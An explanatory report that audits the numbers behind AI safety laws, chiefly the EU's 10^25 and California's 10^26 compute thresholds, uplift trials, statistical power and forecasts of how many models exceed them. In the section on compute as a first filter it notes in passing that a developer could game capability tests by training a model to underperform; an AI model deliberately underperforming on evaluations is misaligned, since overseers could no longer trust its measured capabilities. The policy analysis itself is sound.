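# Auditing the Key Numbers Behind AI Safety Policy

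## The figures in question and what it means to audit them

AI safety policy covers the laws, company rules and international proposals that aim to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or acting outside human control. The worst of these harms have not happened, so policymakers have few accident records. They rely instead on a handful of indirect measures of the danger: how much computing went into a model, how fast models improve, and how much a novice gains from using one. A few of these numbers are now written into the laws of the European Union, California and New York. Auditing such a number means tracing where it came from, redoing the work behind it where the data allow, and judging whether it is reliable enough for the way policy uses it.

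### Training and training compute

The laws mostly concern general-purpose models, the best known of which are the language models behind chatbots. A model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and training sets their values. In the long first stage, called pretraining, a computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then train the model further on worked examples, or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning).

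Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 of them (a one followed by 25 zeros), while ten thousand such chips would need just under twelve days.

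Regulators like compute as a measure because a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as compute increases, as formulas called scaling laws describe. Practical abilities also improve, though less smoothly. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and an outsider can in principle verify it afterwards. But according to the same article, there is no agreed standard for what to count. Most estimates include only the final pretraining run, whereas EU law also counts later training and the computing used to generate artificial training data. The same model can therefore be below a threshold under one counting method and above it under another.

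### What makes a figure an anchor

An anchor figure is a number written into a law or company rule, or given as a main reason for a policy decision. The test is whether a different value would change who is regulated or what was decided.

Compute thresholds easily qualify as key numbers. California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the current wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The difference affects which models are covered. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year fell below 10^26, according to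 IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June, and McCandlish expects that change to bring more Claude models under regulation.

The same quantity can determine which models one law covers but be only background in another. The European Commission estimates in its published answers on the AI Act that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions. If that estimate were wrong by half, the law would still cover the same models. New York's RAISE Act originally applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so the cost estimate would have decided who was covered. The final version dropped the cost test and follows California's definition.

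Only anchors that rest on a scientific claim need a special kind of audit. SB 53's revenue threshold also technically meets the test for an anchor, because the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But the threshold doesn't depend on a claim about AI, and any accountant can check a company's revenue.

Company decisions are harder to tie to a single figure than statutes are. In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a Claude model as well. The company had decided beforehand that the risk would be acceptable if the uplift (the ratio of scores with AI to scores without it) was 2.8 or less. The uplift was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic judged 2.53 too close to the threshold to rule out the danger, and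 released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards and Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ones. This is about the closest available example of two values of an anchor figure leading to two different decisions, but it is not a clean one, because Anthropic also had expert testing and virology tasks that pointed the same way.

### Figures in law and figures that persuade

Readers can see the influence of a number in a statute by reading the text. Most of the other figures have influence because people find them persuasive, and that influence is much harder to document.

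One example is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation group METR produces it, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls it the most cited quantitative measure of AI progress. Neither SB 53 nor Article 51 mentions it. Governments encounter figures of this kind in briefings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, reports that AI agents can now reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It makes no specific policy recommendations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tells governments and the public that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. Nobody can say whether any minister would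 have acted differently if the figure had been sixteen months.

Legislators rarely make these figures easier to trace. The opening findings of SB 53 refer to "advances in AI model capabilities" and to a state report and hearings on the subject, but they cite no measurement of those advances. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are even harder to trace. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its size (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", without specifying a probability.

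A persuasive figure can also affect the law. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, so the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance, could determine when the 10^25 FLOP threshold changes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the rate at about threefold a year, a figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), and concludes that monitors would have to watch a growing amount of computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later estimated about sixfold, which it describes as higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. The difference matters for a regulator because a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would need only 10^24 after about 25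 months at the threefold rate, but after about 15 months at the sixfold rate.

California also requires its technology department to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

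The table below lists each figure with its source, uses and the kind of evidence behind it. The table's latest time-horizon estimate comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Figure | Source | Policy that uses it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | EU legislators | EU AI Act, Article 51 | A chosen cut-off that relies on the link between compute and capability |
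| 10^26 operations | US executive order of 2023, since revoked | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | A chosen cut-off of the same kind |
| Algorithmic progress: about 3x or 6x a year | *Algorithmic progress in language models*; Ho and colleagues | Proposals for verifying treaties; possible updates to the EU threshold | Statistical models fitted to the results of past AI models |
| Scaling laws | Published experiments by AI developers and academics | The reasoning behind compute thresholds | Curves fitted to many training runs |
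| Time horizon: doubling about every 7 months from 2019, about every 3.6 months in the latest estimate | METR, most recently Kinniment and colleagues | Briefings to governments; no legal duty in SB 53 or Article 51 | Tasks timed on skilled people, with a trend line through the models' results |
| Biological uplift: 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Anthropic's own safety rules | A controlled trial with small groups |
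| Expert estimates of catastrophic risk | Surveys of AI researchers and panels of forecasters | Public argument; no probability in SB 53 or Article 51 | Informed opinion |

### Intervals, significance and power

Several of these figures come from small groups of people or short runs of data, so chance can affect them a lot. Three statistical ideas recur, and one invented example can illustrate them all.

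Suppose an AI model doubles people's chance of succeeding at a laboratory task, from 20% to 40%. Researchers recruit twenty people and randomly assign ten to work with the model and ten to work without it. The most likely result is two successes without the model and four with it, a gap of 20 percentage points, which matches the true effect.

The researchers cannot know that. They can report a confidence interval, a range showing how precisely the data pin down the estimate. The method used to construct a 95% interval captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. Here the interval runs from roughly 19 points *worse* with the model to more than 50 points better. The researchers can also test for statistical significance by calculating how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. By convention, a result counts as significant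 when that probability is below 5%. Here it is about 63%, so they report no significant effect, even though the effect is real.

The trial was always likely to miss the model's effect. Power is the probability that a study returns a significant result when the effect exists, and this trial has a power of about 6%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would take 80 to 90 people in each group. With only ten in each group, a gap must be at least 50 points to be significant on the standard test, so the rare trial that does detect the model's effect overstates it by a factor of at least two and a half.

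A finding of "no significant uplift" from a trial like the one above provides almost no information, which matters for policy because the phrase sounds reassuring. Anthropic's groups were about as small, but graders scored each plan on a scale, which gives more information about each participant than a pass or fail. The company reported average scores of 25% ± 13% without AI and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4, but did not define the ±. It could be a confidence interval or the spread between participants, and the precision of the 2.53 figure depends on which.

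Repeated testing causes a different problem. An analyst who runs twenty independent tests on pure noise at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Preregistration guards against this by requiring analysts to publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data.

### Four kinds of check

The easiest check is to recompute the published output from the published inputs. In the Opus 4 trial, dividing 63 by 25 gives 2.52, against a reported 2.53, and dividing 42 by 25 for Sonnet 4 gives 1.68, against a reported 1.70. Rounding in the scores accounts for both differences. Outsiders usually cannot do this check for training compute, because the large developers keep the inputs secret for competitive reasons.

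Reanalysis means analysing the original data again, for example with a different statistical model or a different rule for excluding participants. It requires the raw data, or at least the cooperation of someone who holds them. The consultancy Deloitte, which graded the plans in Anthropic's trial, applied an updated marking scheme to an earlier trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and got an uplift of 1.53. This is a reanalysis of a sort, but the original grader did it, and an independent analyst might have made other choices.

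A replication collects new data, so it can reveal that a result depended on the particular people, tasks or models in the original study, which reanalyzing the old data cannot show. Agreement between two studies is stronger evidence the more independent they are. The two estimates of algorithmic progress in the table use different methods, but Anson Ho is the lead author of both papers.

These three checks test whether the number is right. The remaining one tests whether the number measures what the policy needs, and a figure can pass the other three but fail this one.

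Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, is a good example. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits based partly on this number. A company can compute it exactly, and another can repeat the computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, and notes that it does not depend on later reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that later training alone might be enough to turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers. They add that a model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score, however capable it was. They still support the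 proposal as one part of a larger scheme.

The biological figures raise the same question. Anthropic itself describes written planning trials as substantially weaker proxies for carrying out the work, which also requires materials, persistence and laboratory skill, and says it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, ask that question about tests across the industry. Time horizons mostly cover software and research engineering, so even a perfect measurement of them would leave out other work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes furthest, arguing that there is no scale of AI capability on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" may reflect the choice of scale more than AI capability itself.

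If a developer opened its records, auditors could confirm exactly how many operations it took to train a model, and that the total was below a compute threshold of 10^26, yet learn very little about how dangerous the model is. According to McCandlish, some Claude models below that threshold advanced the frontier of AI. For this reason, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that lawmakers use a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and that they build in a way to update it.

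Whether a figure passes this last check also depends on which aim it is judged against. In its findings, the California legislature said it wanted both to track the most advanced systems and to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A 10^26 threshold serves the second aim well, since few small companies can afford that much computing, but it serves the first only as long as the most advanced models need that much.

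## How the 10^25 and 10^26 compute thresholds were chosen

The number 10^26 was suggested as a threshold before any government adopted it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose 24 listed authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, suggested that a regulator could treat any general-purpose model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous. It made no definite recommendation, because nobody had a rigorous way to tell before training whether a model would be dangerous. It also proposed using the same number as an exemption, so that small companies and academics below it would know the rules did not apply to them. A footnote estimates that this much compute would cost nearly $100 million or more.

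### From a White House stopgap to state law

It is unclear whether the White House took its number from that paper. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) covered any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, security and the results of red-team tests, which are attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. They also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second.

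The order defined the models it targeted by what they could do, such as making it substantially easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon, and the definition included no amount of compute. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for identifying these models, and the 10^26 threshold applied only until those conditions were set.

The best explanation of the 10^26 threshold is second-hand. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), a TIME article, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recounts an administration official saying at a briefing that officials had set the threshold to miss current models but probably catch the next generation. Estimates from the research group Epoch AI fit this account. Epoch estimated that GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had used about a fifth of the threshold,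 and that training compute was doubling every six months. At that rate, developers would reach 10^26 about fourteen months after reaching GPT-4's level. The official was describing a forecast of how much companies would spend on computing, which did not depend on whether the next generation would be dangerous.

The order set a second threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower than the first, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. This threshold has even less support. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the most detailed defence of compute thresholds, are unsure whether one makes sense in biology. Few studies have established scaling laws for specialised biological models, whose abilities depend much more on data quality. These models also need about a hundred times less compute than general ones, so a biological threshold could cover many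 laboratories.

President Trump revoked the order early in his second term, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026). By then the 10^26 threshold had spread. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes it as having "emerged as a standard" for extra scrutiny. Two states have put it into statute, although the White House had meant to replace it. California's SB 53 repeats the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", and New York's RAISE Act follows California.

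A federal executive order of June 2026 takes a different approach. It tells agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls this a sturdier foundation than the 2023 order. The benchmark probably measures something closer to danger than a count of operations does, but it is much harder to audit because outsiders cannot re-run a classified test.

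### The European number

The EU's threshold was in the draft AI Act by early December 2023, in the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). The draft defines a floating-point operation in the same words as the American order, issued five weeks earlier, so the European drafters had the American text or something copied from it. They chose a number ten times lower, and the article that sets it gives no reason for the choice.

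Article 51 of the final law kept the 10^25 threshold and applies it to "the cumulative amount of computation used" for a model's training. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition compares models with each other, so a model could meet it without being dangerous.

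The Commission's later explanations also concern how models rank against each other. According to a trade press account, Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply*, the Commission indicated at a press conference after the deal that it had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, but it left open which existing ones qualified. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as meant to capture "the most advanced models". The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) immediately objected that the threshold was too high. He thought that only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and one or two other models exceeded it.

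Heim and Koessler explain why the two numbers differ. A regulator can set a threshold above the frontier, to cover models more powerful than any that exist; at the frontier, to cover the best current models; or below it, for a wide margin of safety. In 2024 they put the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26. The American order's threshold of 10^26 was meant to be above the frontier, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 was meant to be at it. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. The two governments could have agreed about how dangerous GPT-4 was and still have chosen different numbers, because the Americans wanted reports on future models and the Europeans wanted to impose duties on existing ones.

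### How to calculate training compute

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate of the compute used in pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Predicting a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

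Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure Meta published. It is almost four times the EU threshold and well under half the American one. With the same number of parameters, Meta could have stayed under 10^25 by stopping at about 4.1 trillion tokens, and would have needed about 41 trillion to reach 10^26.

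When a developer keeps those two numbers secret, an outsider can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Outsiders usually have to guess several of these inputs. An error of 30% would matter for a model close to a threshold, though not for Llama 3.1.

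For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active ones. The formula also leaves out all training after pretraining. Heim and Koessler think the law should leave it out too, because scaling laws describe pretraining and because later training usually added only about 1% to the total, or 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. The EU and California both count it. Heim and Koessler's position was the more convincing one in 2024, when the difference was small, but developers have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning, so the choice matters more now.

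### The thresholds in dollars

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates the dollar cost of reaching each threshold. He starts from an Nvidia H100 chip that performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format. At 40% efficiency, the chip completes 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69.4 million at $2 an hour. Clark adds 50% for bugs and failed runs, bringing the totals to about $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25.

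| Estimate | Main assumptions | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Public estimates of operations per dollar | not given | Nearly $100 million or more |
| Clark, H100 chips | $2 per chip-hour, 8-bit arithmetic, 50% added for failures | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| Clark, A100 chips | $0.80 per chip-hour, 16-bit arithmetic, nothing added | $11.9 million (a tenth of the 10^26 figure) | $119 million |
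| Heim and Koessler | $1.80 per H100 chip-hour, final training run only | $7 million | $70 million |
| European Commission | An Epoch AI estimate | Tens of millions of euros | not given |

The choice of number format could explain why the Commission's figure looks too high beside the others. An H100 runs about half as fast in the 16-bit format that many developers were using, which would double Clark's totals to about $21 million and $208 million. None of these estimates includes salaries or earlier experiments.

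Cost was part of the case for compute thresholds from the beginning. A company that can spend $100 million on one training run can also afford to comply with safety rules. The thresholds therefore spare small companies, but this protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $100 million would cost about $10 million seven years later. Clark expected the EU to end up regulating more companies than it had planned for. The first version of New York's RAISE Act added a $100 million cost test, which would have exempted smaller companies for longer but also let more powerful models through as chips got cheaper.

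### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and do not claim that a model becomes dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. They want regulators to use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Tests of what a model can do would then determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this to the approach of American environmental regulators, who first check whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

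Their main argument is that compute is a practical measure. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they know the compute in advance, and a regulator can impose security rules before the model exists. Capability can be tested only after the model exists, and a developer can game the tests, for example by training the model to underperform. Cutting compute to avoid regulation makes the model worse, at least if the developer uses the same methods. A company that rents out chips can also confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article sceptical of the metric, agrees that the criteria have to be clear, because a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty.

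The EU law is mostly consistent with treating the threshold as a first guess, because Article 52 lets a developer whose model exceeds it argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

Compute can be measured early, but the claim that it is hard to hide is weaker, because it describes what chip owners could verify, and very little verification was happening in practice. According to Heim and Koessler, in July 2024 only one model available in the EU had an officially reported compute above 10^25. For the others, including GPT-4, the public had outside estimates.

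Developers also have legitimate ways to stay below a threshold. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told TIME that a threshold gives companies a reason to get similar performance from less compute. Anderljung and colleagues noted that one developer could also openly release a model just below the threshold, and somebody else could train it further. They suggested light rules for open models trained with ten or a hundred times less compute than the threshold.

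### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The 2023 white paper also lists Hooker among its 24 authors, although being listed did not imply agreement with all of it.

Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Scaling laws predict how well a model predicts text, but they are much less useful for predicting which abilities it will have. Better data, training on the outputs of a stronger model, access to tools and extra compute when the model is used can all improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training compute. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models. Hooker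 would prefer thresholds that adjust automatically to the models being released, combined with other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for, but they accept much of the premise. They say that compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, all imperfectly. As a hypothetical example, suppose each correlation were as high as 0.8. In the simplest case, where each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, compared with the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds.

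Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, Llama 3 8B outperforms the older Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters to Llama's 8 billion, a 22-fold difference. But the thresholds are measured in operations, which also depend on the amount of training text, and Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama 3 8B about 7 × 10^23, roughly a fifth as many. The example still supports Hooker, but less strongly than it would if the compute gap were as large as the gap in parameters. Both models are below 10^25, so the comparison is not direct evidence about the most powerful models.

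The objection is more serious for dangerous models that fall below the threshold than for harmless models that exceed it. A harmless model's developer does some unnecessary paperwork and testing, but a dangerous model missed by this first filter may never get the more careful tests that Heim and Koessler want. Heim and Koessler describe this risk, but neither they nor Hooker estimate how often it would occur. Later events have favoured Hooker's position on the 10^26 threshold. A Commission spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, and some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were below 10^26. Still, Heim and Koessler are right that a regulator needs something it can measure before training starts, and the moving thresholds Hooker proposes would also be based partly on compute.

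### What kind of claim a threshold makes

LawAI, a legal research institute, compares thresholds to speed limits, which governments set even though a limit of 65 miles per hour is somewhat arbitrary and 66 is hardly more dangerous. This is a fair answer to the objection that nothing special happens at 10^26, but nobody has records for training compute like the crash records that traffic engineers use. Those records show that people die more often at higher speeds, so engineers can estimate how a different limit would change the number of deaths.

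No study appears to tie either number to a level of danger, and none of the official texts or explanations described above relies on one. When Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 as an example, they believed no general-purpose model yet had sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so they could not have based the number on the compute of a known dangerous model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute as a "very imperfect proxy for risk", which regulators use because it is relatively easy to measure.

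Such a study would have to test models trained with widely different amounts of compute for a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, and find the amount at which the ability appears. This would have been very difficult in 2023. According to Heim and Koessler, the first paper on evaluating models for dangerous capabilities came out only that year. The result would also go out of date as training methods improved.

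The thresholds are meant to pick out the most advanced models, built by the companies with the most money. Auditors can check whether they do, and the European Commission has accepted this standard. In its published answers, it says it may update its threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". As of April 2026, it had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments were asking for one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

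## Compute thresholds against the record of models actually trained

To check whether a compute threshold picks out the most advanced models, an auditor needs a list of models with the training compute of each. Large developers rarely publish that figure, so almost every count of models above 10^25 or 10^26 relies on outside estimates. Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure offers a rare chance to check those estimates.

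### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

The hardware calculation from the previous section is only as accurate as its inputs. Suppose a company is reported in the news to have 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips in its data centre. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed for twelve weeks, they performed about 7 × 10^25 operations. The chip count may be right, but the efficiency and the duration are guesses. At 30% efficiency for eight weeks the total is 3.6 × 10^25, and at 50% for sixteen weeks it is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double each total, and neither California's law nor the EU's distinguishes between the formats.

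Estimators can also work from a model's training cost. After the business school professor Ethan Mollick wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduces. At Clark's rate of roughly $10 million per 10^25 operations, $30 million would pay for about 3 × 10^25 operations, or half that with 16-bit arithmetic.

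The price customers pay is another clue to a model's size, because bigger models cost more to run. Estimating size from price requires guessing the company's profit margin and how efficiently its chips run.

If none of this is available, an estimator can still use benchmark scores. They find models with similar scores and known compute, and assume that the new model took about as much. This overestimates the compute of any developer whose training methods are better than its rivals', because better methods raise scores without extra compute.

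Epoch AI, which maintains the best-known public database of training compute, grades its estimates by confidence. Even in the top grade, an estimate can be off by a factor of about three in either direction, and in the bottom grade by a factor of about thirty. At a factor of three, an estimate of 2 × 10^26 could mean anything from about 7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26, which is too wide a range to tell whether the model exceeds the American threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines ask developers, who have the records, to estimate their own compute to within 30%.

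### Counts and forecasts

Commentators disagree about whether any model exceeds 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above that level. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no current model meets the threshold, which it places "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs.

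The Brookings claim is wrong about the size of the gap. Meta's published 2024 figure for Llama 3.1 is less than a factor of three below 10^26. Brookings also says that five to eight companies fall under the law. That is hard to reconcile with no models being above the threshold, because most of the law's requirements apply only when a developer meets both the revenue test and the compute test, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie reports that outside analysts put a few models above 10^26 in October 2025, which is more plausible.

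More models exceed the European threshold. By June 2025 Epoch had identified over 30 publicly announced models that it believed were above 10^25.

For its 10^26 forecast, Epoch first projects the compute of the largest training run in each future year from trends in investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of training runs. It then distributes compute across the other models in the pattern seen since 2010, with a few near the maximum and many far below it. The median scenario assumes that the largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. In an early version, the median and aggressive scenarios implied unreasonably high electricity use in 2030, so Epoch lowered its investment assumptions.

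Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning made a similar forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), covering both thresholds.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | | 148 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | | 306 |

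Epoch's low and high figures come from separate scenarios, while Kumar and Manning's are the ends of a 90% interval. The forecasts roughly agree. Steady growth between Epoch's two middle figures gives about 120 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range. But this agreement is weak evidence for either forecast, because both extrapolate from Epoch's record of past models.

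The number of models looks likely to reach the low end of the 10^25 forecast. Going from 30 models in mid-2025 to 103 at the end of 2028 would take about 21 new models a year, and Epoch counted about two a month in 2024. Reaching the high end of 306 would take almost 80 a year.

All of these figures depend on what counts as a model. Epoch counts each large training run once, so it treats DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted every released version separately would get a higher number. Epoch also includes only "notable" models, meaning ones that are highly cited, widely used, expensive, state of the art or historically significant. This restriction makes little difference near the frontier but excludes many models far below it. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and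 considered only 156 of them notable.

And no public database can include a model that its developer has never revealed.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably fewer. Kaplan wrote this in an article about pretraining loss and McCandlish in a social media post. Both said that outsiders usually overestimate Anthropic's compute. According to IT之家, McCandlish explained that much of the recent improvement in AI came from better algorithms, so compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people expected.

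Anthropic gave no total for any model, did not say which models were below the threshold, and published little about how it counted compute. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from McCandlish that the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. This rules out the most obvious way of getting a low number, which is to leave that training out. It does not settle whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate training data, or how it treated several releases built on one pretraining run.

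The word "released" also matters. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, points out that Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. The disclosure gives no information about how much compute these three models took.

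Anthropic has an interest in this statement, which makes the company look more efficient than its rivals. McCandlish says Anthropic believes it is more efficient, but admits that it cannot see their data. But the company also disclosed information that competitors keep secret, and used the occasion to argue for a threshold that would bring more of its own models under regulation. To that extent, its basic claim seems credible. Its claim about public estimates is harder to assess, because Anthropic did not say which estimates it meant or how far off they were.

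### How far off the estimates were

One estimate is detailed enough to check. Vladimir Nesov, who posts compute estimates on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. He had inferred the model's size partly from its price. After the disclosure, he thought that some Opus models were probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and he revised his assumptions in the same LessWrong thread.

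| Nesov's assumptions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Computing, as a number of H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |

Applying the formula from the previous section to these inputs gives 3.0 × 10^26 operations before the disclosure and 7.3 × 10^25 after it, a fourfold reduction. The hardware figures are consistent with this reduction, since both versions imply a training run of about twelve weeks at 40% efficiency.

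The new estimate is consistent with the disclosure because Nesov chose the assumptions to make it so. Other assumptions would also have kept the total below 10^26. For example, a model with 350 billion active parameters and the original 120 tokens per active parameter would have taken 8.8 × 10^25 operations. A statement that a total is under 10^26 can show that an estimate was too high, but not which of the inputs was wrong.

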